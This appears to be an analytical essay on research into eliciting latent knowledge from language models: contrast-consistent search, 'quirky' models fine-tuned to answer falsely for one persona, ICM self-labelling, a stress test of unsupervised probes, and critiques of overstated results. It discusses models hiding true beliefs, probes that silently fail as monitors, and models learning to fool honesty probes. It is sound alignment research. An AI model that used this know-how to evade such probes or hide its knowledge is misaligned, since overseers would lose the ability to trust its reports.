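Burns and colleagues did not have a model whose answers contradicted its latent knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* introduced 96 such models, made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets. They answer correctly for "Alice" and make mistakes for "Bob" that follow a different rule in each dataset. In the addition dataset, for example, Bob accepts a sum as correct if its first digit is one too high. In the dataset on capitals, he takes the largest city in a region to be its capital.

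Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, tested them on Bob's, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. They then calculated how much each probe recovered of the gap between two other probes, one trained to copy Bob's answers and one trained and tested on Alice's prompts. For example, if the first has an AUROC of 0.50 against the truth and the second has 0.90, the gap is 0.40. A new probe that scores 0.80 on Bob's prompts has recovered 0.30 of that 0.40, or 75%.

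The best method was logistic regression on contrast pairs, a simple classifier trained with labels, which recovered 89% of the gap. A harder test trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and scored them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. In that test the same method recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

These percentages are averages, and the measure is unreliable when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small. On a dataset about book authorship, both were about 0.64, and dividing by the tiny difference gave CCS a score of roughly minus 1,500%. Mallen and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging the AUROC figures before calculating the overall percentage.

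Probes on the middle layers of a network usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to say. Because an overseer without labels for Bob's prompts can't test which layer works best on them, Mallen and colleagues proposed choosing the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well as the best one on the kind of questions used in training.

The results for CCS were mixed. Trained on Alice's easy questions, it recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones. Because CCS needs no labels, it can also train on questions that nobody can label, but when it was trained on all the data, its score fell to 15%. CCS was also sensitive to prompt wording. On Mistral 7B it recovered 67% when every prompt used the same template and nothing when the prompts used a mixture of templates, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%.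 In its favour, CCS rarely picked up Bob's mistakes. A CCS probe that did well on the training questions generally did well on Bob's too, which was much less true of probes trained with labels.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model had stopped answering honestly, without working out the right answers. They recorded the probes' outputs at every layer on Alice's easy questions and measured how far each new case was from that pattern. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. They did worst on the datasets where the models had barely learned to answer differently for Bob, which suggests that they were responding to the change in behaviour and not just to an unfamiliar name.

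The experiments with quirky models are good evidence for the loose sense of ELK. They show that a model trained to give false answers can keep the true ones in a form that a simple probe can read, even on questions harder than any that people labelled. They are weaker evidence on whether the probe is a human simulator, because a probe could also get every question right by reporting what a well-informed person would say. The fine-tuning that taught the models Bob's mistakes also taught them to answer correctly for Alice, and a model never trained to answer correctly on a subject might not hold its knowledge in a form that is as easy to read.

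### Learning from a model's own labels

Burns and other researchers at Anthropic returned to unlabelled data in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). They agreed with the objection that many prominent features besides knowledge are logically consistent, so they looked for a further condition that labels should meet. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a model label a set of examples and then fine-tunes the model on those labels, without using a probe.

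ICM looks for labels that predict one another. Suppose the examples are maths problems with proposed solutions, each to be labelled "true" or "false". For a candidate set of labels, the method hides one, shows the model all the others, and records the probability the model assigns to the hidden one. It repeats this for every label and adds the logarithms of the probabilities. The total is high when all the labels follow a single idea that the model recognises, such as whether the arithmetic is correct.

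Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so ICM subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as calling two different answers to the same problem correct:

score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Here the constant α sets the balance between the two parts. There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM starts with a few random labels, typically eight, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score and sometimes keeps one that lowers it, but less often as the search goes on.

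The table compares the accuracy of Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels with that of the same models fine-tuned on the labels that came with each dataset. The figures for CCS use its best layer and the better of its two labellings.

| Task | Trained on the dataset's labels | ICM | CCS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Judging answers to questions that invite common misconceptions | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
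| Choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not reported |

In the task on helpful replies, each label in the dataset came from one human annotator, and ICM did better than training on those labels. Wen and colleagues found the results suspiciously good, so they reran the experiment from a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on another model.

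The task with blog posts comes closest to the situation ELK is about. Five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time, so they could not have supervised the model well, but the bloggers had stated their own gender, so the researchers could check the answers. The gap between what the model and people can tell is real here, whereas the quirky models only simulate it. However, everyone understands the concept "written by a man", so the task does not test whether a method can translate a concept that people lack.

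Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM was bound to fail. ICM had to pick the better of two poems, and the researchers had privately decided that a poem mentioning the sun was always better. It did no better than chance. ICM can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model for the task. Wen and colleagues also noted in Anthropic's summary of the work that ICM can't handle long inputs, because it has to show the model many examples at once.

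Wen and colleagues tested ICM at commercial scale by using it to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then training a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet on the resulting preferences. Another Anthropic model scored the assistant about the same as one trained on professional human labels. The ICM-trained assistant was better at chat and safety, and worse at maths and coding. They still wanted people to check that the model interprets its instructions as intended.

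ICM has no guarantee of the kind ARC wanted. A language model learns by predicting human text, so it can also predict what people believe, and labels that follow a common false belief would be as consistent with each other as true labels. The result on common misconceptions is some evidence against that worry, since labels that followed the misconceptions would not have been 91% accurate. But it covers only one benchmark, and the researchers had its answers.

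### The stress test of 2026

Such benchmarks may be too easy. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that they usually lack three difficulties that real uses would have:

- a feature that is more prominent to the model than truth
- a training set in which nearly all the examples have the same label
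- questions that the model cannot answer

The researchers built datasets with each difficulty and used them to test easy-to-hard methods and methods that use no labels, such as CCS and PCA. The easy-to-hard probe learned from simple labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Roger, who had tested CCS with random probes, co-wrote the paper.

To test the effect of prominent features, the researchers showed a model two solutions to a school maths problem and asked which was correct. In some prompts, a professor endorsed a randomly chosen solution. These endorsements lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two, which suggests that the size of the drop depends on how much a feature stands out to the model.

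The same problem appeared with more natural data. When the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only a group of methods that combine many PCA probes did better, and the same combination didn't help in a similar test on news-site comments, where the labels matched toxicity instead of the feature that the prompt asked about. Canavan and colleagues also tried the cluster-based repair for CCS and found no appreciable improvement.

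*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a forum post, had already raised the second difficulty. It pointed out that Burns and colleagues used only balanced training sets, and showed that unbalanced ones can stop CCS from working. Canavan and colleagues tested a realistic case, in which a method has to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. They made 99% or 100% of the training examples safe, because anyone looking for rare attacks will have mostly safe examples to train on.

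No method trained on these examples scored an AUROC above 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which was not trained on them, reached 0.87 on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 on one with 8 billion. These figures may be too high, because more than half the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones, contained steps written by a weaker model, which gives a classifier a clue unrelated to malice. Imbalanced training data did not always hurt. On the maths problems, CCS did at least as well when trained only on wrong solutions as when trained on an equal mix of right and wrong ones, but much worse when trained only on right ones.

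For the third difficulty, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give the maths solutions scores near the extremes and the opinions scores in the middle. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths problems. This share approaches 100% when the opinions cluster in the middle and is 50% when the method is equally confident about both. Every method scored below 60%, including some that classified the maths solutions well. In Anthropic's summary of the work, Canavan and colleagues gave the example of a technique that ended up labelling all the politically liberal answers as correct.

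According to the paper's abstract, no technique reliably does well on any of the three challenges. The researchers did not test ICM or other methods that fine-tune the model. They did test a related method that needs less compute, in which the model labels examples, reads its own labels, and labels the examples again. Earlier work had found this method about as accurate as prompting a model with ICM's labels. The political opinions were an artificial addition to the maths problems, and some methods simply learned to tell the two subjects apart.

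### Silent failure

Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures only because they had the right answers. A method that needs no labels is most useful where nobody has any, and nobody could see the same failures there. Their example was using such a method to catch AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice.

An invented case shows how this could happen. A company has records of 10,000 actions by its AI agents, 100 of them illegal. It trains an unsupervised probe on the records, and the probe learns to separate actions with long explanations from actions with short ones. Its outputs are confident and consistent, so its loss is low. The company tests it on a few simple cases where everyone agrees on the answer. The illegal actions in those cases happen to have long explanations, so the probe passes. The company sees the same numbers it would see from a working probe,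 and would learn of the mistake only when an illegal action the probe missed caused harm.

The published scores also depend on information that the company wouldn't have. Canavan and colleagues, like Burns and colleagues before them, used the right answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". Nobody could do that in the invented case, and choosing the wrong end would make a good detector clear the illegal actions and flag the legal ones.

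ARC's human simulator fails silently in the same general way, since it is right on every question that people can check. The stress test raises that worry through measurements on real models, and it shows that a probe can fail this way without simulating anyone if it learns a feature that correlates with the truth on the questions people check.

Canavan and colleagues recommended that developers of such methods test them on datasets with the difficulties expected in real use. They added that a method could pass their own tests and still meet an unforeseen problem. One problem they left out is an AI system deliberately interfering with attempts to read its knowledge.

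## Whether the broad use brought researchers in

Experiments with disappointing results can still help a field if they attract people who go on to do better ones. This may be the best defence of the loose sense of ELK, but nobody seems to have argued it in full, so a reader has to piece it together from posts, reviews and comments. It runs roughly as follows. ARC's strict problem looks too hard to work on, so researchers pose a version they can test on today's models. They publish the results at machine-learning conferences, which reach people who would never read ARC's report. Some of those people contribute methods and datasets, and in time their findings help to answer ARC's original question.

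### How hard the strict problem looked

Christiano and colleagues did not think the problem was intractable, and they hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. Burns was less confident about theoretical work in general. In a 2022 companion post, which explains how the CCS paper fits into a wider plan for alignment, Burns worried that much of the theory was "either ungrounded or intractable". Burns also complained that many experiments avoid the central difficulty because their methods would fail on systems more capable than people. In an interview in January 2023, Burns called some of the theory "too worst case" and argued that trained networks generalize far better in practice than that theory allows for.

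Some readers found ARC's report hard to read. One LessWrong reviewer praised it highly but said they gave up after the first few pages. Another forum user called the problem a philosophical rabbit hole. A contest entrant who had learned a lot from the report wrote that people often complained about its length and density. The entrant also found it strange that one counterexample could rule out a proposal, and would have preferred to rank proposals by how much they were likely to reduce the risk.

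These are only a few comments, all from people who had already found the report. ARC's contest in January and February 2022 is better evidence on whether the difficulty kept people away. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, a total of $274,000. The CCS paper came out ten months after the contest.

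To win a prize, a proposal had to get past every counterexample ARC had listed. Sam Marks won one for a strategy that requires the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the vault's camera to show a false picture of the diamond, and does it faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, so the camera doesn't record it going up. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, and a direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. A human simulator reports a theft on the ninth and a safe diamond on the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

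ARC responded with the example of a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" into a sentence changes the predictor's state only slightly but greatly changes what it describes, so in this case the direct translator is the reporter whose answers change abruptly.

ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but wrote that most of them explored approaches it had already considered. The contest was more successful at getting people to think about the problem than at producing new ideas. An essay urging people to enter explained that ARC, then just Christiano and Xu, mostly wanted to use the contest to find researchers to hire.

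The entrant who complained about the counterexample rule also said that the contest led alignment researchers in Berkeley to hold weekend retreats on ELK and discuss their strategies over meals. Many junior researchers used the problem to find out whether theoretical work suited them. The entrant guessed that at least 100 people had engaged with it, and quite plausibly more than 500. A friend whom the entrant invited to Berkeley to work on ELK stayed in the field and later took a research position at Anthropic, on a different topic.

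The contest shows that the strict problem could attract people when the broad use of the term hardly existed. It doesn't show how many it would have attracted without the prize money and the chance of a job, which probably account for some of the 197 proposals.

### A version that today's models can test

The second step in the argument is better supported, because Burns gave a reason to think that experiments on present models could teach us about future ones. People can judge most of a present model's outputs, so training on human feedback more or less works. It won't work for a model that knows much more than people. A method that learns from human labels may therefore succeed today for a reason that won't apply to future models.

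A method that uses no labels doesn't depend on people knowing the answers. It treats a question people can answer the same way as one they can't, so Burns thought its success on the first kind was some evidence about the second. The companion post presents this as a problem similar to ELK, studied from a "non-worst-case" perspective. Burns took up ARC's question but still treated the worst case as part of what ELK meant.

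Burns also pointed out a weakness in the argument. Current language models may represent only something like what a person would say is true, while a more capable model might also represent its own conclusions. A probe could do well today by finding the first, which would make it a human simulator.

A commenter also objected that Burns hoped to use features that neural networks happen to have, and that a method depending on them might stop working once developers trained against it. For example, if developers reward a model whenever a probe classifies it as honest, the model may learn to get that classification without becoming honest. Burns agreed that the proposal wasn't robust enough to withstand such training, but thought it covered a large part of the difficulty and was easier to make progress on.

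### Conferences, people and datasets

Burns and colleagues presented the CCS paper as a poster at the 2023 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper brought part of ARC's question to a mainstream audience, but someone who saw only its title and keywords would not have come across ARC's name for it, "eliciting latent knowledge". The title uses "discovering latent knowledge", and the keywords include "AI alignment", "honesty" and "truthfulness" but not ELK.

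In a comment on LessWrong, Burns wrote that winning academics over to AI safety was more tractable and more important than most people on the forum believed. Burns thought the main obstacle was that most academics expected advanced AI to be a long way off. These views explain why someone might want to publish at such a conference, but they aren't evidence of how many academics the CCS paper won over.

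A review of the paper, written about a year later for LessWrong's annual review, is more useful. The reviewer first credited the paper with introducing the idea of unsupervised knowledge discovery, or finding what a model knows without using labelled answers. After others objected, the reviewer changed this to say that the paper had brought the idea to a broader audience, and added that it was definitely an introduction for many academics.

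The same review concluded that "empirical, average-case ELK" was worth studying. The reviewer had expected CCS to fail, and its results were a significant reason the reviewer became more convinced that researchers should try the simplest method first. This is direct evidence that work using the term broadly changed somebody's mind about how to do research, but it isn't evidence of recruitment, because the reviewer already worked on alignment.

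The review lists two forum posts and four papers that discuss or build on CCS. The papers include *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* by Levinstein and Herrmann, and *The Geometry of Truth* by Marks and Tegmark. None of the six titles contains "eliciting latent knowledge". Most of these researchers seem to have been responding to Burns's paper, and they described the subject as truth, lying or knowledge.

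The best evidence that the name itself attracted researchers comes from EleutherAI. On its project page, headed "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", the group credits ARC with identifying the problem and says it is building on CCS. Belrose, who works there, co-wrote the paper on quirky models, which added new datasets. ARC's report seems to have motivated the group's work, and CCS seems to have provided the method. Both would still have been available if everyone had kept "ELK" for the strict problem and called the experiments something else.

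Researchers have kept using some of the datasets. Canavan and colleagues trained their easy-to-hard probe in 2026 on a dataset from Marks and Tegmark. Three of the paper's five authors did the work through MATS, a programme that pairs people entering alignment research with experienced mentors. So new researchers are still joining this line of work, but Canavan and colleagues called their subject "unsupervised elicitation".

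LessWrong's list of links to Burns's companion post roughly shows when interest was highest. It includes five posts and comments from December 2022, 15 from 2023 and two from early 2024. Some are only weekly summaries or announcements of the interview. Others propose extensions of CCS or report new experiments, such as the post on unbalanced training sets. One from December 2023 is about detecting when an AI has tampered with measurements, which is close to the SmartVault scenario.

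### Is honesty simpler than a good score?

The last step, from experiments back to ARC's question, depends on the hypothesis that "report the truth" is an easier rule for a network to learn than "minimize loss". This hypothesis appears in a comment on the companion post, apparently by Christiano, since Burns's reply refers to "your current thinking on ELK". The commenter considered testing it a key priority for AI alignment.

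When people supply the labels, a reporter that only minimises loss is a human simulator, and one that reports the truth is a direct translator. Both get the same training score, so which one training produces may depend on which is simpler. Developers can penalise complexity, and training may favour simpler solutions even without a penalty.

These invented figures illustrate the hypothesis. Suppose a model's activations at some layer are a list of 4,000 numbers, and the truth of a statement corresponds to a single direction among them. A probe can read that direction with 4,000 weights and one constant. If a reporter needs five million weights to predict what a human rater would believe, a penalty on complexity will strongly favour honesty. Now suppose a much larger model encodes the same information in a tangled way, so that reading it takes 50 million weights. If simulating the rater still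 takes five million, the penalty will favour the simulator.

ARC's breaker described the second situation by making the predictor bigger, and worst-case ELK requires a strategy that works even there. Experimenters can measure how complicated an honest reporter has to be on models of increasing size to estimate whether real models are heading towards that situation. If an honest reporter stays simple, ordinary methods may be enough for a long time. Otherwise, developers will need a worst-case solution sooner.

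The commenter thought the hypothesis had better than even odds of being true, at least for some time after AI passes human level, and that something rather strange would have to happen for all the approaches Burns discussed to fail. The commenter regarded ARC's focus on those failures as a choice of method. On that view, the focus is more compatible with the loose sense of "eliciting latent knowledge" than the builder and breaker game might suggest. Burns put the odds at 75–80%, mostly because that figure includes cases where developers could easily modify a model to make the hypothesis true.

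The commenter was more cautious about what CCS had shown. A model probably represents something close to the answer it is about to give, so it isn't surprising that a probe can match direct questioning. Only the improvement over direct questioning counts as evidence for the hypothesis. The commenter estimated that CCS closed about half of the gap between direct questioning and a probe trained with labels. By the paper's averages, it closed about 40%, or about a quarter after Burns and colleagues adjusted the model's threshold. A probe may also learn from labels what the task requires, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to interpret.

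Later experiments on current models partly support the hypothesis. Probes trained on labelled easy questions could recover most of the quirky models' knowledge about hard ones, so the truth was at least simple to read. Other experiments suggest that human simulators may be simple too. Farquhar and colleagues found probes that predicted the opinion of a character in the prompt, but cautioned that the probes might have been matching words.

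ARC's human simulator had to compute what a person would conclude. A language model may already have computed this, because predicting human text often requires representing what the writer believes. In that case, a probe could read "what a person would say" as easily as it reads the truth, and a penalty on complexity would not help to choose between them. None of the commenters made quite this argument, which bears directly on ARC's problem, but it follows from combining their hypothesis with the later experiments.

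### Telling a model's beliefs from human ones

Burns had expected a probe to find several truth-like features, and proposed searching for all of them and then identifying the right one. If there were only two, one for what people believe and one for what the model believes, researchers could compare them on questions too hard for anyone to answer. The human feature should give probabilities near 50% on those questions, while the model's feature should be confident. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information would be enough to identify the right feature, and thought that even ten bits, enough to pick one out of 1,024, would be manageable.

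One commenter objected that people are often confident and wrong, particularly if somebody has deceived them. In ARC's story, for example, an onlooker who sees the diamond on camera is sure it is there. Burns replied that researchers can choose test questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

Another commenter argued that the number of candidates could be far larger. Suppose a model stores *d* unrelated facts, each along its own axis of the activations, with +1 for a true statement and −1 for its negation. Any direction that combines all the axes, each with a plus or minus sign, gives a statement and its negation opposite scores, so it passes the consistency test. There are 2^*d* such directions. Ten facts give 1,024, the number Burns thought manageable, but 100 give about 10^30.

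The commenter did not expect real models to store facts so neatly, but thought they might group them, for instance into things that one political party believes and another doesn't. A third commenter replied that a network has too few parameters to hold exponentially many features. The two were using "feature" differently, since the earlier commenter counted any direction that passes the test, even if the model doesn't use it.

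The commenter who had raised the problem also suggested a way round it. Researchers can check whether any consistent probe classifies a new plan differently from obviously good plans, and reject the plan if one does, without identifying the model's own belief. This would still rule out a theft that fools people, because one of the candidate probes tracks the model's own belief and would classify the theft differently. The method would also raise false alarms, including cases where people would wrongly suspect something. It is close to the ensembling in ARC's practical appendix, and a good example of the loose work leading somebody to think about the strict problem. More candidates mean more rejected plans, so the method needs some way to exclude uninteresting candidates.

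The experiments have done much less to address concepts that people lack. The commenter who was apparently Christiano wanted tests on systems such as Go-playing programs, which don't learn from a large body of true sentences. Such a system may know things about a position that nobody has put into words, so researchers could use it to test whether a reporter can translate unfamiliar concepts. Burns replied that such work was under way, and an October 2023 post that links to the companion post is about finding concepts in AlphaZero, which learned Go and chess by playing itself. Most of the loose work consists of language-model experiments, which do not test whether a reporter can translate such concepts.

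### What would have happened anyway

Even if all five steps happened, the broad use of the name may not have caused them. Probes are much older than ELK. The LessWrong reviewer recalled researchers using them to interpret image models by 2017 and attaching simple classifiers to parts of networks before the end of 2015. Even without ARC's report, somebody would very probably have trained probes on the truth of statements in language models.

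The field was also growing quickly. One alignment researcher guessed that the number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 20 in 2018 to between 300 and 1,000 by around 2024. A growing field produces more papers on almost any of its topics. There seems to be no published count, even a rough one, of papers that use "eliciting latent knowledge" each year. Anyone making one would need to compare it with the growth of alignment research as a whole, and to separate papers about ARC's problem from those that only borrow the phrase.

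One commenter on the companion post thought CCS spread so widely because ARC's report had recently come out and ELK was "new and exciting", because interpretability was arguably the leading direction in alignment research at the time, and because CCS gave a clear mathematical account of truth, which people wanted to see work. Another commenter thought a misleadingly favourable impression of the results had also helped.

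If the first reason is right, some of the audience for the loose work came from the strict problem. Astral Codex Ten presented ELK to general readers in July 2022, five months before the CCS paper appeared. The argument that the loose sense recruited researchers depends on people having moved from the experiments to ARC's question, but the cases that are easiest to trace went from the contest to the experiments.

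Marks won a prize in ARC's contest and then studied how language models represent true and false statements. Vikrant Varma, who shared a prize with Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar, later worked at Google DeepMind on Farquhar and colleagues' critique of CCS and gave a talk about it in July 2024. Stefan Schouten, another winner, is apparently the Schouten who worked with Bloem to rewrite the CCS search as an eigenvalue problem.

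## Whether the broad use inflated claims of progress

The publicity that drew people to the experiments may also have misled them. Experimenters score their methods on questions with known answers, but eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem about things people can't check. A reader who knows the name may therefore mistake a high score for progress on ELK that the experiment could not have measured.

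Suppose a method answers 90% of a set of checkable questions correctly (the figure is invented). It may be reading what the model knows, in which case it should do about as well on plans that fool people. Or it may be reporting what a person would think, in which case it will be wrong about every one of those plans. The method would score 90% either way, so the score is no reason to prefer either explanation. A reader who began by thinking them equally likely should expect 45% on the plans that fool people, but a reader who assumes from the name "eliciting latent knowledge" that the method reads what the model knows will expect 90%.

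### A general complaint about borrowed terms

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticised several ways in which papers mislead readers, including their choice of words. Some papers use names that suggest more than the work has shown, and others use a precise technical term loosely. By using a term loosely, researchers can hide a lack of progress "by redefining an unsolved task to refer to something easier". Reading comprehension, for example, was once a grand challenge of AI, but the term now means doing well on particular datasets. In one dataset of questions about news passages, 73% of the questions could each be answered from a single sentence.

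Steinhardt also co-wrote the 2022 paper on contrast-consistent search (CCS). Lipton and Steinhardt admitted to the habits they described, gave examples from their own papers, and expected to fall into them again.

ELK doesn't quite fit the complaint about precise terms, because ARC itself used the bare name loosely. It is closer to what Lipton and Steinhardt call a suitcase word, one that packs several meanings together. They accept such words as names for broad ambitions, like "artificial intelligence" for a university department, but think they cause confusion in technical arguments. On that view, a group can reasonably title its project page "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", but it risks confusion if it reports a percentage under that heading.

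The word "latent" is also ambiguous. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses it for facts that the people asking the questions have not measured, while many experimenters use it for facts that a model represents but does not state. If researchers train a model to say that two and two make five, its knowledge of the right sum is latent in the second sense but not the first, because anyone can add two and two.

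Lipton and Steinhardt argued from examples and did not measure what readers came to believe. Finding out whether the same thing happened with ELK requires looking at what the papers claimed and how people responded.

### What five papers claimed

The table covers five prominent or recent papers, not a random sample, so it can't show how common overstatement is.

| Paper | Main claim in the abstract | What the researchers tested | What they wrote about the worst case |
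| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burns and colleagues, 2022 | CCS finds knowledge without labels, beats direct questioning by 4% on average, and stays accurate under misleading prompts | Six models on 10 datasets with known answers | ELK is a worst-case theoretical problem, and theirs is an empirical one |
| *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, 2023 | The best probe recovers 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on harder questions | Models trained to make mistakes on 12 datasets with known answers | Nothing under that name, but an appendix describes a similar case they did not test |
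| Cywiński and colleagues, May 2025 | Methods with and without access to a model's internals are effective in a "proof-of-concept setting" | 20 models, each hiding one common noun | Nothing, though they call the hidden knowledge relatively simple |
| *MechELK*, 2026 | 84.7% average accuracy, and success in 78.3% of cases where the model's own answer is wrong or evasive | Three benchmarks with known answers | Nothing |
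| Harris and colleagues, 2026 | Describing the evaluator during training improves behaviour in two proof-of-concept experiments | Even-handed news articles and one-digit addition | Nothing, though they call the studies "intentionally small" |

Only Burns and colleagues told readers that ELK is a harder problem than the one they had worked on. They said this in their discussion of related work, and in a section on limitations they added that they had not tested CCS on models that lie. In their abstract they call the results an initial step. Some of the paper's headings make stronger claims than the text below them. According to one heading, CCS finds a representation of truth that holds across tasks, but in the text they conclude only that models may have a representation related to truth and that CCS may approximately find it. Another heading describes CCS as robust to misleading prompts,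 although the prompts had seriously misled only one of the six models.

The abstract of the quirky-models paper is also cautious, describing probes that "usually" report what a model knows and results that "show promise". The main text explains why the questions had to be checkable, but the most important limitation is in an appendix. In the experiments, the model had a truthful way of answering, which it used for "Alice", and the probe could learn from that. Mallen and colleagues point out that a model might instead always rely on a process that doesn't track the truth, and that might give wrong answers only where people can't check. This is very close to ARC's human simulator. The paper leaves this case to future work, and a reader who stopped at the conclusions would not learn of it.

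According to another appendix, the models, which had at most 12 billion parameters, generally could not produce output that is hard for people to evaluate. The gap in knowledge that motivates ELK was therefore absent, and the researchers knew this.

Cywiński and colleagues claimed only a proof of concept and hedged their title with "Towards". But their discussion says that interpretability methods can "reliably extract the secret word", which fits poorly with their results. They tried two such methods, one that converts the activations in a middle layer into predicted words and one that breaks them into features that a person can label. With one guess for each of ten replies, each method found the secret at least once for 35% of the models. With five guesses per reply, or up to 50 per model, the first method rose to 75% and the second to 55%.

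A simpler method did better. The researchers gave the model's hints to a second language model, which guessed the word correctly at least once for 95% of the models. They played this result down because the method probably wouldn't work on a model hiding a complicated objective. That is a fair reason, but they hadn't tested the interpretability methods on such a model either. Two sentences after using the word "reliably", they acknowledged that no method was close to perfect even in this simple setting.

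Harris and colleagues were open about how little they had tested. In the addition experiment, the model accepted 47.4% of users' wrong answers before any training and 47.9% after training that partly rewarded agreement. Describing the evaluator during the same training lowered the share to 21.6%. That figure is an average, and the paper reports that the method worked in six of nine training runs and failed in the other three. In the news experiment, the method raised the share of even-handed responses from 49.8% to 64.8%. But the same model scored 82.0% before training on slanted articles, although it refused more often. Harris and colleagues explained that they were testing whether the method could limit the damage from biased data.

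They use ELK less carefully. They cite CCS as evidence that models often hold knowledge they do not express, without mentioning later work that questioned what CCS finds. The news experiment measures whether a model treats both political sides alike, which has little to do with what the model knows.

### When the answer is part of the method

*MechELK* has more serious problems. It defines latent knowledge in terms of a single question that the model gets wrong. The model counts as having latent knowledge of the right answer if some weighted sum of its activations at some layer is higher for the right answer than for any wrong answer.

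Almost any model would pass this test on almost any question. The paper gives four candidate answers and activations of 4,096 numbers as typical sizes. To make the first answer win, it is enough to find weights that give it a score of one and the other three a score of zero. This means solving four equations with 4,096 unknowns, which is possible as long as the four sets of activations are linearly independent. By this definition, a model has hidden knowledge of nearly everything it gets wrong. The same calculation also works if the chosen winner is a wrong answer.

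The procedure also starts from the correct answer. The first step is to find features that are more active when the question is followed by the right answer than by a wrong one. The procedure keeps those that make the model more likely to give the right answer, adds them to the model's activations, and records the output. If the experiments followed these steps, the researchers were pushing the model towards an answer they already had, so higher accuracy is not evidence of latent knowledge. An overseer who doesn't know whether the diamond is in the vault couldn't carry out the first step.

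The paper's averages are also inconsistent. The abstract gives an average accuracy of 84.7%, 6.2 points better than CCS, but the six results in the main table average 83.4% for the new method and 74.0% for CCS, a lead of 9.4 points. The abstract therefore overstates the accuracy and understates the lead, which looks more like carelessness than exaggeration. The conclusion still calls the method a promising tool for overseeing advanced AI.

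The main flaw is that the method takes the fact it is meant to recover as an input. This would have been obvious under the strict sense of ELK, because the problem begins with overseers who lack the answer. It was easier to miss under the loose sense. If ELK means recovering facts that a model fails to state, a method that is given the fact can still seem to count.

### How readers received CCS

CCS is the best evidence of how this work was received because so many people wrote about it. According to its review on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI's alignment team was very excited about it, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called it "Very Dignified Work!"

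Some readers had doubts from the start. In 2022 a forum user who had already posted about the paper's strengths wrote a second post to temper the hype. The user objected that Burns and colleagues had measured whether answers were correct, which measures latent knowledge only if everything the model believes is true. The user understood this choice, since nobody has a direct measure of latent knowledge. But CCS might work on factual questions and do worse on those that matter more for safety, such as whether an AI is planning to kill everyone.

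The same user noted that 71% accuracy still means 29% of answers are wrong. Direct questioning may also have been too weak a baseline, because a prompt asking the model to be an accurate AI system might have improved its answers. The criticism reached the research literature a year later, when Farquhar and colleagues cited the post.

Readers of Burns's companion post raised other doubts. One was not convinced that the approach would solve problems like ELK even in the average case. Burns had also said it was basically wrong to think models could not learn honesty without human supervision, and another commenter, apparently Christiano, called this "kind of an overstatement". The commenter argued that methods without labels work when a model represents the truth simply, and that ordinary training with labels should then work as well. This commenter did not object to the comparison with ELK,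 despite having more reason than most to protect ARC's term.

The LessWrong review, written about a year after the paper, called the results "somewhat overstated". The reviewer thought some claims had not held up and others could easily mislead readers. The reviewer complained that Burns et al. repeatedly said CCS used no labels but mentioned their use of the test answers in only one sentence. The review added that a fairer comparison would noticeably lower the headline figures, though colleagues who had looked into it thought the results generally survived.

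While writing the review, the reviewer mistakenly came to believe that a later part of the paper had solved the labelling problem. They puzzled for about five minutes over numbers that didn't make sense before realising that this part was about training with fewer examples. The reviewer works on alignment but does not specialise in this kind of research, and spent about four hours rereading the paper and earlier work. A casual reader could easily have made the same mistake.

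A reply to the review went further and said many people had "dramatically overrated" the results because they misunderstood what Burns and colleagues had done, misunderstood why the method worked, and wrongly expected it to work in many cases where it doesn't. The writer still admired the ideas in the companion post.

Another commenter agreed that people had overrated CCS, but thought they had done so no more than with other work that "went viral" in the same community. The first commenter accepted this and added that the misconceptions about CCS seemed to have had a much larger lasting effect, probably because the underlying ideas were good.

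These are the opinions of a few people on one forum. Nobody counted the misled readers or asked them what they had believed. The reviewer and the commenters were also describing the alignment community, whose members were the most likely to have read ARC's report, so ignorance of the strict sense is not a convincing explanation for most of the excitement.

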